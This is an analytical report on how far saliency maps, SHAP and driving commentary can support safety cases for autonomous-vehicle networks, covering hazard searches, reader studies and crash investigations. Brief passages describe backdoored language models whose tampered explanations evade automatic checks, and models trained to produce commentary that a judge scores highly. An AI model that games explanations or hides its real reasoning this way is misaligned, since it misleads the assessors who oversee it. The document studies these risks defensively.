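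Suppose a network drives on when a lamp post's shadow falls across a waiting pedestrian, which happens in one crossing approach in 50,000. To get the bound down to that rate, the developer would need 150,000 independent approaches whose explanations show no fault, or 250,000 if explanations reveal the fault 60% of the time. The developer could instead test whether the car yields on that many approaches, which bears directly on the claim.

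### Dividing up the ODD

Random sampling draws most of its frames from ordinary driving. A developer can instead list the conditions in the ODD and sample each one. Burton recommends choosing tests to cover edge cases and equivalence classes (groups of inputs that the system should handle alike). For crossings, a developer might list four kinds of daylight, three road surfaces, three speed bands, four crossing layouts and four pedestrian positions, which makes 576 combinations.

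Drawing 300 independent frames for each combination of conditions gives rare combinations as much attention as common ones, but it requires 172,800 frames. Yang and colleagues' attribution method takes 1,270 seconds per scene, so one machine would need about seven years to explain them all. Sixteen well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, but they could miss a fault that occurs only when low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian behind a signpost coincide.

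A developer can combine the results for separate conditions into an overall rate only if it knows how often each condition occurs. The overall rate is Σ wₖpₖ, where wₖ is the share of driving in condition k and pₖ is the rate of wrong reliance there. Any error in the shares carries over into the overall rate.

The list also contains only conditions that somebody thought of. If nobody listed lamp-post shadows, a frame with one goes into the box for its daylight, surface, speed, layout and pedestrian position. The developer could fill all 576 boxes and report complete coverage. If the developer recorded in the right season, three or four of the 172,800 frames might contain the shadow, but somebody would still have to notice their odd maps among all the others.

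Heatmaps can reveal some gaps in the list. If the maps in one box fall into two groups, the network is probably processing those scenes differently, and the developer should split the box and find out what separates the groups. Delzer and Bender's results suggest that this method will work for a large subgroup with a simple cue but will often fail when the subgroup makes up only one image in fifty.

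### Common reliance, rare failure

Supporters of explanations can reply that a network may often rely on the wrong feature but rarely fail because of it. A network that brakes for painted stripes endangers people only where the paint has worn away, but an explanation could reveal the fault at any painted crossing. If the method reveals the network's reliance on stripes 40% of the time and its misses are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten explanations will reveal it.

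The published cases fit this argument. A fifth of the horse photographs contained a source tag, so maps of 20 randomly chosen horse photographs would have a 92% chance of exposing it, even if only 60% of maps of tagged photographs did so. The link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score in GTRS also came from ordinary traffic.

Delzer and Bender's accuracy figures understate how useful their results are for this purpose. The researchers scored SpRAy on finding a cue chosen in advance, and counted other groupings as failures. In one set of medical images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that appeared in only one class. In the hair-colour photographs, it often grouped them by background. Both may be unintended shortcuts, which a developer looking for faults would want to investigate.

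The calculation for ten maps depends on their misses being independent. Ten maps from a method that traces outlines would all miss the stripes, but a second method that works differently might expose them.

Once a developer has corrected common faults, such as the reliance on stripes, the faults left in the network will tend to be those that arise in few frames or that the explanation method can't expose.

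## Using explanations to find hazardous conditions

An explanation used to find hazardous conditions only has to suggest a condition worth testing. Engineers already search for such conditions without explanations, so explanations are worth using only if they help engineers find conditions that the usual methods miss, or find the same conditions sooner.

### From insufficiency to hazard

SOTIF analysis follows a chain from a weakness to a crash. The weakness is a functional insufficiency, such as a planner that responds poorly to people whose legs are out of view. It has no effect until a triggering condition exposes it, for instance a low wall beside a crossing. The planner then outputs a path that doesn't slow down, and this hazardous behaviour causes harm if the person steps out. Burton adds that insufficiencies have causes, such as gaps in the training data, and that a wrong output leads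 to an unsafe action only if later processing fails to correct it. A developer can therefore add training data, exclude the condition from the ODD, or add a monitor that brakes.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can fix the system for a known hazardous scenario and retest it, but finding the unknown ones is harder. Engineers work forwards from a suspected weakness to the conditions that would expose it, and backwards from an observed failure to its cause. The standard lists scenario factors to start from but gives no concrete method for identifying new conditions, as Adee, Gansch and colleagues point out in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023). Engineers can use general techniques such as system-theoretic process analysis, which examines when a control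 action like braking would be unsafe. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues apply it to triggering conditions in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2023).

A study by Adee and colleagues of a lidar detector at Bosch gives an idea of what a search yields without explanations. Two experts first modelled the causes of missed detections, such as occlusion and reflections. A program then learned the model's probabilities from recorded drives and flagged the test scenes that fitted the model badly, on average under 4% of them. The experts reviewed 62 scenes flagged for missed detections and named a possible new condition in 33 of them.

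The analysis produced ten candidate conditions, one of which was a labelling error rather than a property of the road. The researchers tested the three that were common enough and had labelled data. Adding traffic density to the model cut the number of badly fitting scenes by about 25%, and the experts accepted it. Adding vehicle activity, such as parked or moving, raised the number by 29%, and they rejected it. The result for driving context was inconclusive because nearly all the data came from highways. All three tests used recorded data, so none varied the condition while holding the rest of the scene fixed.

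### One loop, from failure to fix

Explanations could be used at three points in this process. A saliency map of an ordinary scene might suggest a new candidate condition. After a failure, maps might suggest what the failing scenes have in common. After a fix, they might show whether the network still depends on the feature that caused the failure. The example below uses all three, with invented figures.

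A planner fails to yield to a pedestrian in 40 of 5,000 randomly chosen simulated approaches. Occlusion maps of the 40 failures show little, because the planned speed in those scenes hardly depends on the pedestrian. An engineer therefore maps similar approaches in which the car did yield. In these, covering the pedestrian's legs raises the planned speed far more than covering the head or torso. Something hides the legs in 26 of the 40 failures, so the engineer proposes hidden legs as the triggering condition.

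The engineer tests this by building 200 new scenes, each in three versions that differ only in what hides the person. The columns show three possible outcomes, in failures per 200 approaches.

| Version | Legs matter | Any hiding matters | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in full view | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low wall hides the legs | 31 | 31 | 3 |
| Sign hides an equal area of the upper body | 4 | 29 | 3 |

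Without the sign, the first two outcomes would look the same, and the engineer might retrain the planner on people behind low walls while it still failed for people behind signs. If neither kind of hiding matters, the engineer rejects the condition and looks for something else the 26 scenes share, perhaps striped construction barriers.

Each version of a scene also needs repeating with small random changes, because a single failure may be a fluke of one image. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) generated nine images of each of 1,200 street scenes and scored car detectors on their median result for each scene. In one pair of images, slightly more occlusion cut a detector's confidence that it had found a car from 32% to 0%.

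Suppose the planner does rely on seeing people's legs. The developer estimates how often walls, pushchairs and parked cars hide legs at crossings in the ODD, retrains the planner, and tests it on 200 new scenes with low walls. If failures fall from 31 to 4, the fix has worked for low walls. New explanation maps can then suggest whether it will work elsewhere. If the planned speed still depends almost entirely on the legs, the planner may have learned only to recognise people behind walls, and the engineer should next test it with a person behind a pushchair.

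Testing an explanation takes 600 simulated approaches in this example, so if only one in ten is right, the developer runs 6,000 approaches for each confirmed condition. Random testing can take far more. If a condition is present in one approach in 5,000 and the car fails 15% of the time when it is, a tester would need about 33,000 random approaches to expect one failure. On those figures, testing explanations would take no more approaches than random testing if at least one explanation in 55 were right. Even someone who would exclude explanations from a safety case could accept using them to find hazardous conditions.

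But random testing is a weak baseline, so explanations also have to do better than engineers who pick conditions from a list and test them the same way. In Adee and colleagues' study, one of the experts' three tested candidates was accepted.

### What published searches found

Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) describe HUDD, a tool that groups a network's failures by heatmap, much as SpRAy groups a classifier's images, in the hope that each group has one cause. Its heatmaps score the relevance of neurons inside the network as well as pixels. An engineer then works out what the images in each group have in common. Fahmy and colleagues report that HUDD identified every distinct cause of error in their tests on automotive networks.

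The same group describes a fuller version of the loop in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022). For each HUDD group, a search program steers a simulator towards images whose heatmaps resemble the group's. The program collects some images on which the network fails and some on which it succeeds, and a second program derives a rule that separates them. A rule might be that the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle exceeds 45 degrees. For each rule, the researchers generated 500 new images that satisfied it and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 500 random images.

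The study derived rules for 26 of 31 groups of failures from three networks. For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy on matching images differed significantly from accuracy on random ones. One network had 87.0% accuracy on random images, but between 6.2% and 79.8% on matching images, depending on the rule. One of the five groups without a rule may have lacked one because its failures involved jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. Retraining on images generated from the rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

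This is the best published yield for the whole loop, but the networks monitor a driver's head and face, not the road. The confirmation rate is also weak evidence that the heatmaps helped, because the search program was looking for images on which the network fails and might have found real weaknesses even from badly formed groups. A fair test would run the same search from groups formed without heatmaps, which the study didn't do.

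*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of forming the groups. The researchers included HUDD's developers, who had no motive to make it look bad. They took images that six networks had handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed, so they knew the cause of each failure. They tried 99 combinations of methods and measured purity, the share of a group's images with the same cause. Methods that used heatmaps or autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild an image) had a median purity of 65%. Methods that grouped images by general visual features, taken from networks trained on everyday photographs, had a median of 80%, and the best averaged about 95%.

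Two of the six networks process road images, one to predict the steering angle and one to locate cars. The researchers added noise to these images or blurred, darkened or rescaled them, which changes the whole image. As Attaoui and colleagues explain, heatmaps are poorly suited to identifying such causes because they show which regions drove the output. The road tests did not include local conditions such as a half-hidden pedestrian, which a heatmap has a better chance of revealing. The results are therefore good evidence against using heatmaps to diagnose darkness or a faulty camera, but weak evidence about conditions that affect one part of the scene.

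Both kinds of grouping also work less well for rare causes. One of the best methods identified every cause behind more than 18% of the failing images, but only 85% of the less common causes. On the road, a cause of a tenth of all failures would be common. The approach also needs a labelled test set that already contains the rare cases, which *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) calls unrealistic.

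Saliency maps did better at guiding a search for failures. In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) tested the DAVE-2 steering network on simulated roads, each defined by a line through 12 points. Starting with 55 roads on which the car stayed in bounds, they moved one point at a time until the car left the road. Their program used saliency maps recorded along the drive to choose which point to move, while the baseline, DeepJanus, made changes without them. After 15 rounds, the best of nine settings had made the car fail on 95% of the roads, against 65% for DeepJanus. After 30 rounds, the figures were 95% and 84%.

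All nine settings beat the baseline at both points, so the early advantage is probably real, though it shrinks with time. Computing the maps added little time, because running the simulator takes much longer. But using the maps to decide which way to bend the road did not significantly help. The maps did seem to help in choosing where to bend it, but a simpler signal, such as where the car had strayed furthest from the middle of its lane, might have done as well, just as an ensemble of networks predicted failures better than ThirdEye's maps did. Chen and colleagues also counted failing roads rather than distinct conditions, so fifty roads where the car fails at a sharp bend would count as fifty failures but give a SOTIF analyst only one triggering condition.

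| Work | Network | Yield | Yield without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahmy and colleagues | Driver's head and face | 31 groups, 26 rules, 25 confirmed | Not measured |
| Attaoui and colleagues | Six, two of them for road images | Median purity 65% (heatmaps or autoencoders) | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | Steering | Up to 95% of roads after 15 rounds | 65% |
| Adee and colleagues | Lidar detector | No explanations used | 10 candidates, 3 tested, 1 accepted |

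None of the four studies carried out the full process of deriving a triggering condition on the road from a saliency map or concept analysis of a driving network, confirming that condition by test, and comparing the yield with a search that used no explanations. The case for using explanations to find hazardous conditions rests on a faster search for steering failures and a successful loop from explanation to test inside the car's cabin.

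Search methods that don't use explanations are also improving. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) use a model that matches images with text to label each pedestrian by ODD attributes such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. They then search automatically for the combinations of these attributes on which the detector does worst.

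Their method has to allow for wrong labels, which dilute a weakness. If the labelling and detection errors are unrelated, the error rate that the program observes for a labelled group is

observed rate = p × (rate in the true group) + (1 − p) × (rate outside it)

where p is the share of labels that are right. Suppose that a detector misses 40% of heavily hidden people and 5% of everyone else, and that 60% of the "heavily hidden" labels are right. The program would observe a miss rate of 26%, which could put the weakness well down the list. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this, but their method can find weaknesses only along dimensions that somebody has listed, and heatmaps can sometimes expose gaps in such a list.

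### When the first cause ends the search

In the loop about hidden legs, the explanation fitted 26 of the 40 failures. If the fix removes all 26, the failure rate falls from 0.8% to 0.28%, the maps look sensible, and the team has a clear account of what went wrong. The team could easily close the investigation there, with 14 failures unexplained. A map makes this more tempting than a bare list of failures does, because it offers a cause that is easy to follow. The studies above didn't measure whether engineers who receive maps stop searching sooner, so the size of this risk is unknown.

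Two rules would reduce the risk of accepting a wrong explanation. The team can write down a rival explanation before each test, which the hidden-legs test needed because of the sign. It can also keep a record of failures that no confirmed condition accounts for. Adee and colleagues' experts did something similar when they marked 29 of the 62 flagged scenes as having no identifiable condition. Adee and colleagues also warn that the apparent effect of traffic density, the condition they accepted, might come from a third factor missing from their model.

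Confirmed conditions don't show how many remain, but a random sample can give a rough idea of how often the remaining ones would cause failures. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of conditions that turned up exactly once by the size of the sample. Suppose the team eventually traces the 14 leftover failures to low sun (8), wet leaves on the road (3) and three conditions that each caused a single failure. Dividing three by the 5,000 approaches sampled gives an estimate of about six failures in every 10,000 approaches from conditions nobody has yet identified, even if every known condition were fixed.

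A developer who uses explanations to find hazards still needs a separate random sample of approaches to estimate what the search missed. The estimate can't include failures found by the guided search, because the search doesn't choose approaches at random. The developer also has to draw a new random sample after the last fix.

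## Whether engineers and assessors can spot a wrong explanation

An explanation affects a safety case only through the people who read it. The likelihood ratios in the braking example depend on a reader recognising a strange map and acting on it. Five studies between 2020 and 2026 tested how a total of 717 people read or reacted to explanations. The participants were data scientists, people with mixed experience of machine learning, and people in a driving simulation. None of the studies set out to recruit safety assessors, so conclusions about assessors rest on an analogy with these groups.

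### Data scientists and faults in plain view

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and a tool for explaining it. The model used American census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants had SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The other six had a generalised additive model, a type of model that is easy to read because it adds up one curve per input.

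The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they set the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which put a sharp spike in the plots at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants voiced suspicion or confusion about the spike. One who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues in the exercise and rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

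This counts against the leads-only position as well as against supporters of explanations. The plots accurately showed a real fault, as a lead should, but most of the readers did not follow it up.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half received explanations in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model, but they rated their explanations about as reasonable as the other group rated the true ones, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds considered it ready. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation measured, and more than half did not understand the scores at all.

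Participants who had used machine learning for longer read the plots a little more accurately and gave slightly lower deployment ratings. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on the passenger records of the Titanic. The novices treated the plots as the truth, while the experts checked them against their own knowledge but often dismissed them. Several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two traced the oddities to their source.

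The novices answered 80.9% of the test questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Nobody in the study was over 30, and a veteran assessor might read explanations quite differently. Still, an assessor who made the experts' mistake would blame the method for a strange heatmap and not investigate further.

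Careless reading weakens the evidence that a reader accepts. Suppose a reader accepts every map that isn't strange, and also half of the strange ones because they overlook the strangeness or explain it away. With the rates from the braking example, they would accept the map 95% of the time when the network relies on the pedestrian and 80% of the time when it does not. Their approval would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.19, compared with 1.5 for a reader who catches every strange map.

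### Testers who judged the output instead

A test using saliency maps of photographs is closer to the driving case than one using tables of census data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

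One model was sound and four were faulty. The testers firmly rejected three of the faulty models: one that had learned from wrong labels, one whose top layer the researchers had reset, and one that received breeds it had never been trained on. They rejected these mainly because the answers were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. The fourth faulty model relied on the background of the photograph. Its median rating was 2 with two kinds of map and 3 with another, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Most testers reported that the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

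The testers hesitated over the model that passed its tests for the wrong reason, which is the kind of model explanation maps are supposed to help with.

Every tester in that study received maps, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed. A larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, included a control group that received only the model's answers. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and told only some of them that the model might rely on a shortcut. The explanations were SmoothGrad saliency maps, which average gradient maps over noisy copies of the image; TCAV scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names; and lists of influential training images. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely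 not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, readers not warned | Shortcut model, readers not warned | Sound model, readers warned | Shortcut model, readers warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The study concludes that none of the methods worked for readers who had not been warned, because no group clearly rejected the shortcut model. Among the warned readers, only those with TCAV rejected it. That conclusion is fair if explanations are used as grounds for approving or rejecting a model. The ratings in the table give slightly more support for using explanations to decide what to test next. Among unwarned readers, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the sound model 4 and the shortcut model 3, while the control group rated both 4. A 3 means that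 the reader is undecided, which might be enough to prompt another test.

TCAV's success also depended on the researchers knowing which shortcut to look for, because a user has to name a concept before the program can score it. An assessor who suspects that a car brakes for painted stripes could name stripes, but would be unlikely to think of the shadow of a lamp post. The study also tested a blurred background, a shortcut that is hard to see, and neither the maps nor TCAV reliably exposed it even when the researchers looked for it. Haze on a camera lens would be a similar cue on the road.

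### Why a red patch on a pedestrian is persuasive

Readers often judge a map by whether it matches their expectations. In the 2020 study, 30% of the testers who rated the sound model with plain gradient maps said they chose their rating because the map highlighted the part of the image they expected, as did 40% of those with SmoothGrad.

People have unusually strong expectations about what a driver should look at. They may disagree about whether the ears or the muzzle identify a terrier, but everybody knows that a driver at a crossing should look at the pedestrian. If an explanation marks the pedestrian in red, the reader has no reason to check it further, even if the network braked for the crossing's stripes.

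The reader also supplies the story, inferring from a red patch that the network recognised a person and decided to yield. Even when given scrambled explanations, one participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey put together a story about a married, college-educated private-sector employee and wrote that the high predicted income "makes actual sense". In driving commentary, the model writes the story instead of the reader.

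*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports a simulated driving study with 232 participants in which errors in the vehicle's explanations made people less comfortable relying on it, less satisfied with the explanations, less confident in its driving and more inclined to take control themselves. The study measured passengers' attitudes, but an assessor has to decide whether a stated reason is the real one. A passenger can notice an explanation that conflicts with the road ahead, but "Slow for the pedestrian" fits the scene when a pedestrian is there, even if the network braked for the crossing stripes.

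Because the developer usually chooses which maps to include, a reader who receives four sensible ones can't tell how many others the developer computed.

### When explanations helped

Explanations have helped readers when the model was simple or the explanation described its behaviour as a whole. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, readers of the additive model's plots answered factual questions more accurately and with less mental effort than readers of SHAP plots, and were quicker to lose confidence in the model when the explanations were scrambled. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, at least for tabular data.

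*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested understanding more strictly. Crowdworkers studied models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, then edited reviews to make each model less sure of its answer. For a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, people shown the weights did better than people shown no explanation. For BERT, a neural language model, popular local explanations gave no such advantage, but a list of word weights from a simple model trained to imitate BERT did help. Such a copy is imperfect, as Rudin objects, but it taught people something true about how BERT would respond. The result may not carry over to driving, because a patch of a camera image, unlike a word, has no fixed meaning.

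A program can sometimes judge explanations better than people do. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) covers language models that label texts and write a short summary to support each label. Tampering with the training data made some models give wrong labels to certain inputs. The summary often didn't fit the wrong label, so an automatic check of whether the summary was grounded in the text flagged many of the bad cases. The check needed no access to the model's internals. It worked much less well when the tampering also covered the explanations, and a second check recovered only part of the loss. The paper describes explanations as useful evidence but not as guarantees.

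### Explanations made to look good

That weakness is general. Published work shows that a developer can make explanations look acceptable without changing the model's behaviour. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes cases in which two popular post-hoc methods, SHAP and LIME, consistently produced fair-looking explanations for models that discriminated. It also cites a proof that this remains possible even when everybody can observe the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. The survey adds that auditing can still be useful, but that there is a limit to what any post-hoc method can guarantee. These cases concern discrimination, not driving, and nothing in them suggests that car makers manipulate explanations.

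Even rare deception would weaken the evidence from explanations, especially for the best methods. If one in ten developers with a faulty network doctored their explanations so that they always looked sensible, the share of faulty networks with sensible maps would rise from 60% to 64% for the method in the braking example, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.4. For a much better method, the share would rise from 5% to 14.5% and the ratio would fall from 18 to about 6.

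Selective choice is probably far more common, and the person doing it may not think of it as misleading. An engineer might try several methods and file the maps from one that is easy to read, much as any author chooses a figure. This still severely weakens the evidence. In the earlier example, choosing the best of three maps cut the ratio from 1.5 to 1.07.

Training can also make explanations look better without anyone intending to deceive. If a developer rewards a model for consistent commentary, as Foutter and colleagues did, the model may only learn to produce commentary that the judge scores highly. An assessor would then see fewer strange explanations whether or not the network had improved. The assessor could not tell from the file whether it had, and the developer might not know either.

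*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), accepts that explanation methods are useful for making discoveries in research and improving models in industry. However, it calls their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures and consumer protection "questionable". According to *BSI* (2025), a summary by the trade association Silicon Saxony, the problems include disagreement between methods and the ease of manipulating explanations. The BSI wrote the paper partly for experts on the committees putting the EU's AI Act into practice, and it covers AI products in general, not vehicles.

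The BSI's view is close to the leads-only position. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) makes the same distinction between using explanations for debugging and using them for certification. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a harsher conclusion without assuming that anyone cheats. It argues that readers can learn nothing definite about a model from current local explanations unless the developer also asserts that the model's decision function is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. A developer can't honestly call a network with billions of parameters simple, so a driving company would have to show stability for each scene.

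### Four safeguards for the assessor

An assessor who computes the explanations independently, on the released network, does not have to trust the developer's maps. This would expose forged or mislabelled maps and reveal the strange ones that the developer left out. It would take a moderate amount of computation. Even with Yang and colleagues' slow attribution method, one machine could process 200 scenes in about three days.

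Developers may refuse to hand over the network. *ExpProof* (2025) presents a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove it computed an explanation correctly for a particular model without revealing the model. Neither this proof nor the assessor's own computation helps if the developer trained the network to produce innocuous explanations, as *ExpProof* acknowledges, because the maps would be computed correctly but still be misleading.

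An assessor can check a written explanation against the network's activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this on language models in a small setting where the researchers knew whether each statement was true. The program used trained probes to read the activations and flagged any statement that contradicted a high-confidence probe reading. Every flag was correct, but the check caught only 27 of 733 statements because the probes could not read most of the relevant content with enough confidence. After the researchers trained the model to keep that content readable, the check could verify all of that content. An assessor can't do this alone, since the developer has to build the model to be checkable.

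The assessor should also choose the scenes. Suppose a developer computes 20 maps and submits the best four. If a network that does not rely on pedestrians still produces a sensible map 60% of the time, the developer will almost always have four sensible maps to submit, so they provide almost no evidence that the network relies on pedestrians. Now suppose the assessor picks the 20 scenes, receives every map and requires at least 16 to be sensible. A network that relies on pedestrians and produces sensible maps 90% of the time would pass in 96% of cases, and the other network would pass in 5%, a likelihood ratio of about 19. This figure is optimistic because errors in maps from the same method are rarely independent.

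The scenes also have to be private. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that change their answers to a regulator to pass an audit while treating everybody else as before. It shows that a regulator who relies on a public dataset is easy to fool, and works out when private knowledge of the right answers prevents this. The paper is about fairness audits, but the reasoning also applies to an assessor who draws scenes from a well-known driving benchmark.

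An assessor needs to suspect a particular cue to choose scenes well. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise that a saliency map can confirm reliance on a visible cue only if the image contains the cue and the map explains the output that the cue favours. For the stripes, the image must show a painted crossing and the map must explain the output "slow down". Even then, the maps in their tests often highlighted the cue when the model was ignoring it. An assessor who can run the network can also test the suspicion directly, without a map.

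Fixing the method in advance is the easiest safeguard. If the developer names one explanation method, with all its settings, before anyone computes a map, the ratio in the best-of-three example returns from 1.07 to 1.5. It can't rise further, because committing to a weak method doesn't make it stronger. The plan should also define what counts as a strange map, since Kaur and colleagues' participants were good at finding reasons for whatever they had just seen. Committing to an expectation has a drawback, though. Naqvi and colleagues' experts began with hypotheses, and many stopped consulting the plots once they felt they understood enough. One person could therefore write the definition, and another, who does not know which network produced which map, could apply it.

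Networks with a deliberately planted shortcut can be used to measure how often explanation maps are wrong, and also how often the people reading the maps are wrong. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two study designs that would suit assessors. In one, readers receive explanations from a model with a known bug, while a control group receives only its predictions. In the other, readers compare two models that score about equally well, only one of which has the bug, and the researchers count how often readers prefer the sound one.

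For the claim about yielding, the doctored network would have to pass the same 3,000 approaches as the sound one, or assessors would reject it on its test results, as the testers in the dog-breed study did. The organisers should not tell the assessors what kind of shortcut to expect, because the 2022 study suggests that a warning changes the result, and assessors on a real project get no warning.

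If assessors reject half of the doctored networks from test results alone, and explanations raise that to 70%, such an exercise would need about 93 independent readings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An assessor who catches ten doctored networks out of ten has shown, with 95% confidence, only that they would catch at least 74% of similar ones. Assessors would also have to read files from sound networks, because someone who rejects every network would also catch all ten doctored ones.

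## Explanations in crash investigation

An assessor has to judge how a car will behave at every crossing in its operational design domain (ODD), while a crash investigator has to find out why a particular car hit someone. The investigator must establish what happened, what the system detected and decided, why it decided that, and what would prevent a repeat. After three well-documented American crashes, investigators answered these questions mainly from logs, and they mentioned no saliency map, probe or other post-hoc explanation in their published findings. But those cars ran software with intermediate steps that people could read, which an end-to-end network may lack.

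### Tempe, Mountain View and San Francisco

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and built a timeline from it. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified her in the 5.6 seconds before the crash: vehicle, unknown object, vehicle again, several switches between the two, bicycle, unknown object, and then bicycle.

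The switching mattered because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever it reclassified the object. It treated an unknown object as stationary and assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, so it never predicted that the woman would cross in front of the car. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule then suppressed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms.

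The log also shows that the software made the mistake while the car still had time to stop. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase braking at up to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software reclassified the woman as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and predicted she would stay in the next lane.

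At the NTSB's request, Uber estimated the effect of its later software changes by running the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 version. Uber reported that this version would have classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is useful evidence that the crash was preventable, although Uber ran the test itself. The new version contained several changes, so the test can't show which of them would have prevented the crash.

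Even a perfect explanation of the driving software would have left out other causes of the crash. In its final report, the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. According to her phone records, the operator was streaming a television show. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and the company's decision to remove the second operator from its test cars.

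Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver's distraction, probably by a phone game. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a memory card in the car showed that Autopilot was on and recorded its set speed and a steering input to the left 5.9 seconds before impact. The article lists faded lane lines, bright sunshine and a vehicle ahead as likely reasons for the steering error.

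This explanation is believable because the software had a simple job. In a lawsuit over the crash, a Tesla engineer testified, "If there are clearly marked lane lines, the system will follow the lane lines", according to a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* reports that the car had also steered towards the same spot 24 days earlier, then corrected itself two seconds later, which is good evidence of a recurring fault.

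In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for a fraction of a second, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Exponent reviewed the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame.

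The collision software recorded a side impact because the lidar sensors it relied on had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view just before the impact. It therefore tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but it drove on because the map had mislabelled the lane's edge. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies in the SOTIF sense.

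Detailed logs did not settle which standard to apply to the robotaxi. Exponent calculated that it would have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had just landed in its lane. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. Koopman agrees on the data but uses the same 0.78 seconds to argue that the robotaxi reacted too slowly for a computer driver.

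### Why those logs were enough

The recorded "side impact" was an inaccurate description of the crash, but it was why the car pulled over, because the code that chose the manoeuvre used that value. The record was therefore faithful by design, as were the changing classifications of the woman in Tempe. A probe read-out or a sentence of commentary is not guaranteed to reflect what the system used to choose its action.

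Even a learned component can produce a useful log of this kind. Cruise used a neural network to predict other road users' movements, and Exponent did not need to explain how the network computed its predictions. The logged paths of the other car and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the planning software did not account for that possibility. An investigator could identify that omission from the network's output and the planner's design.

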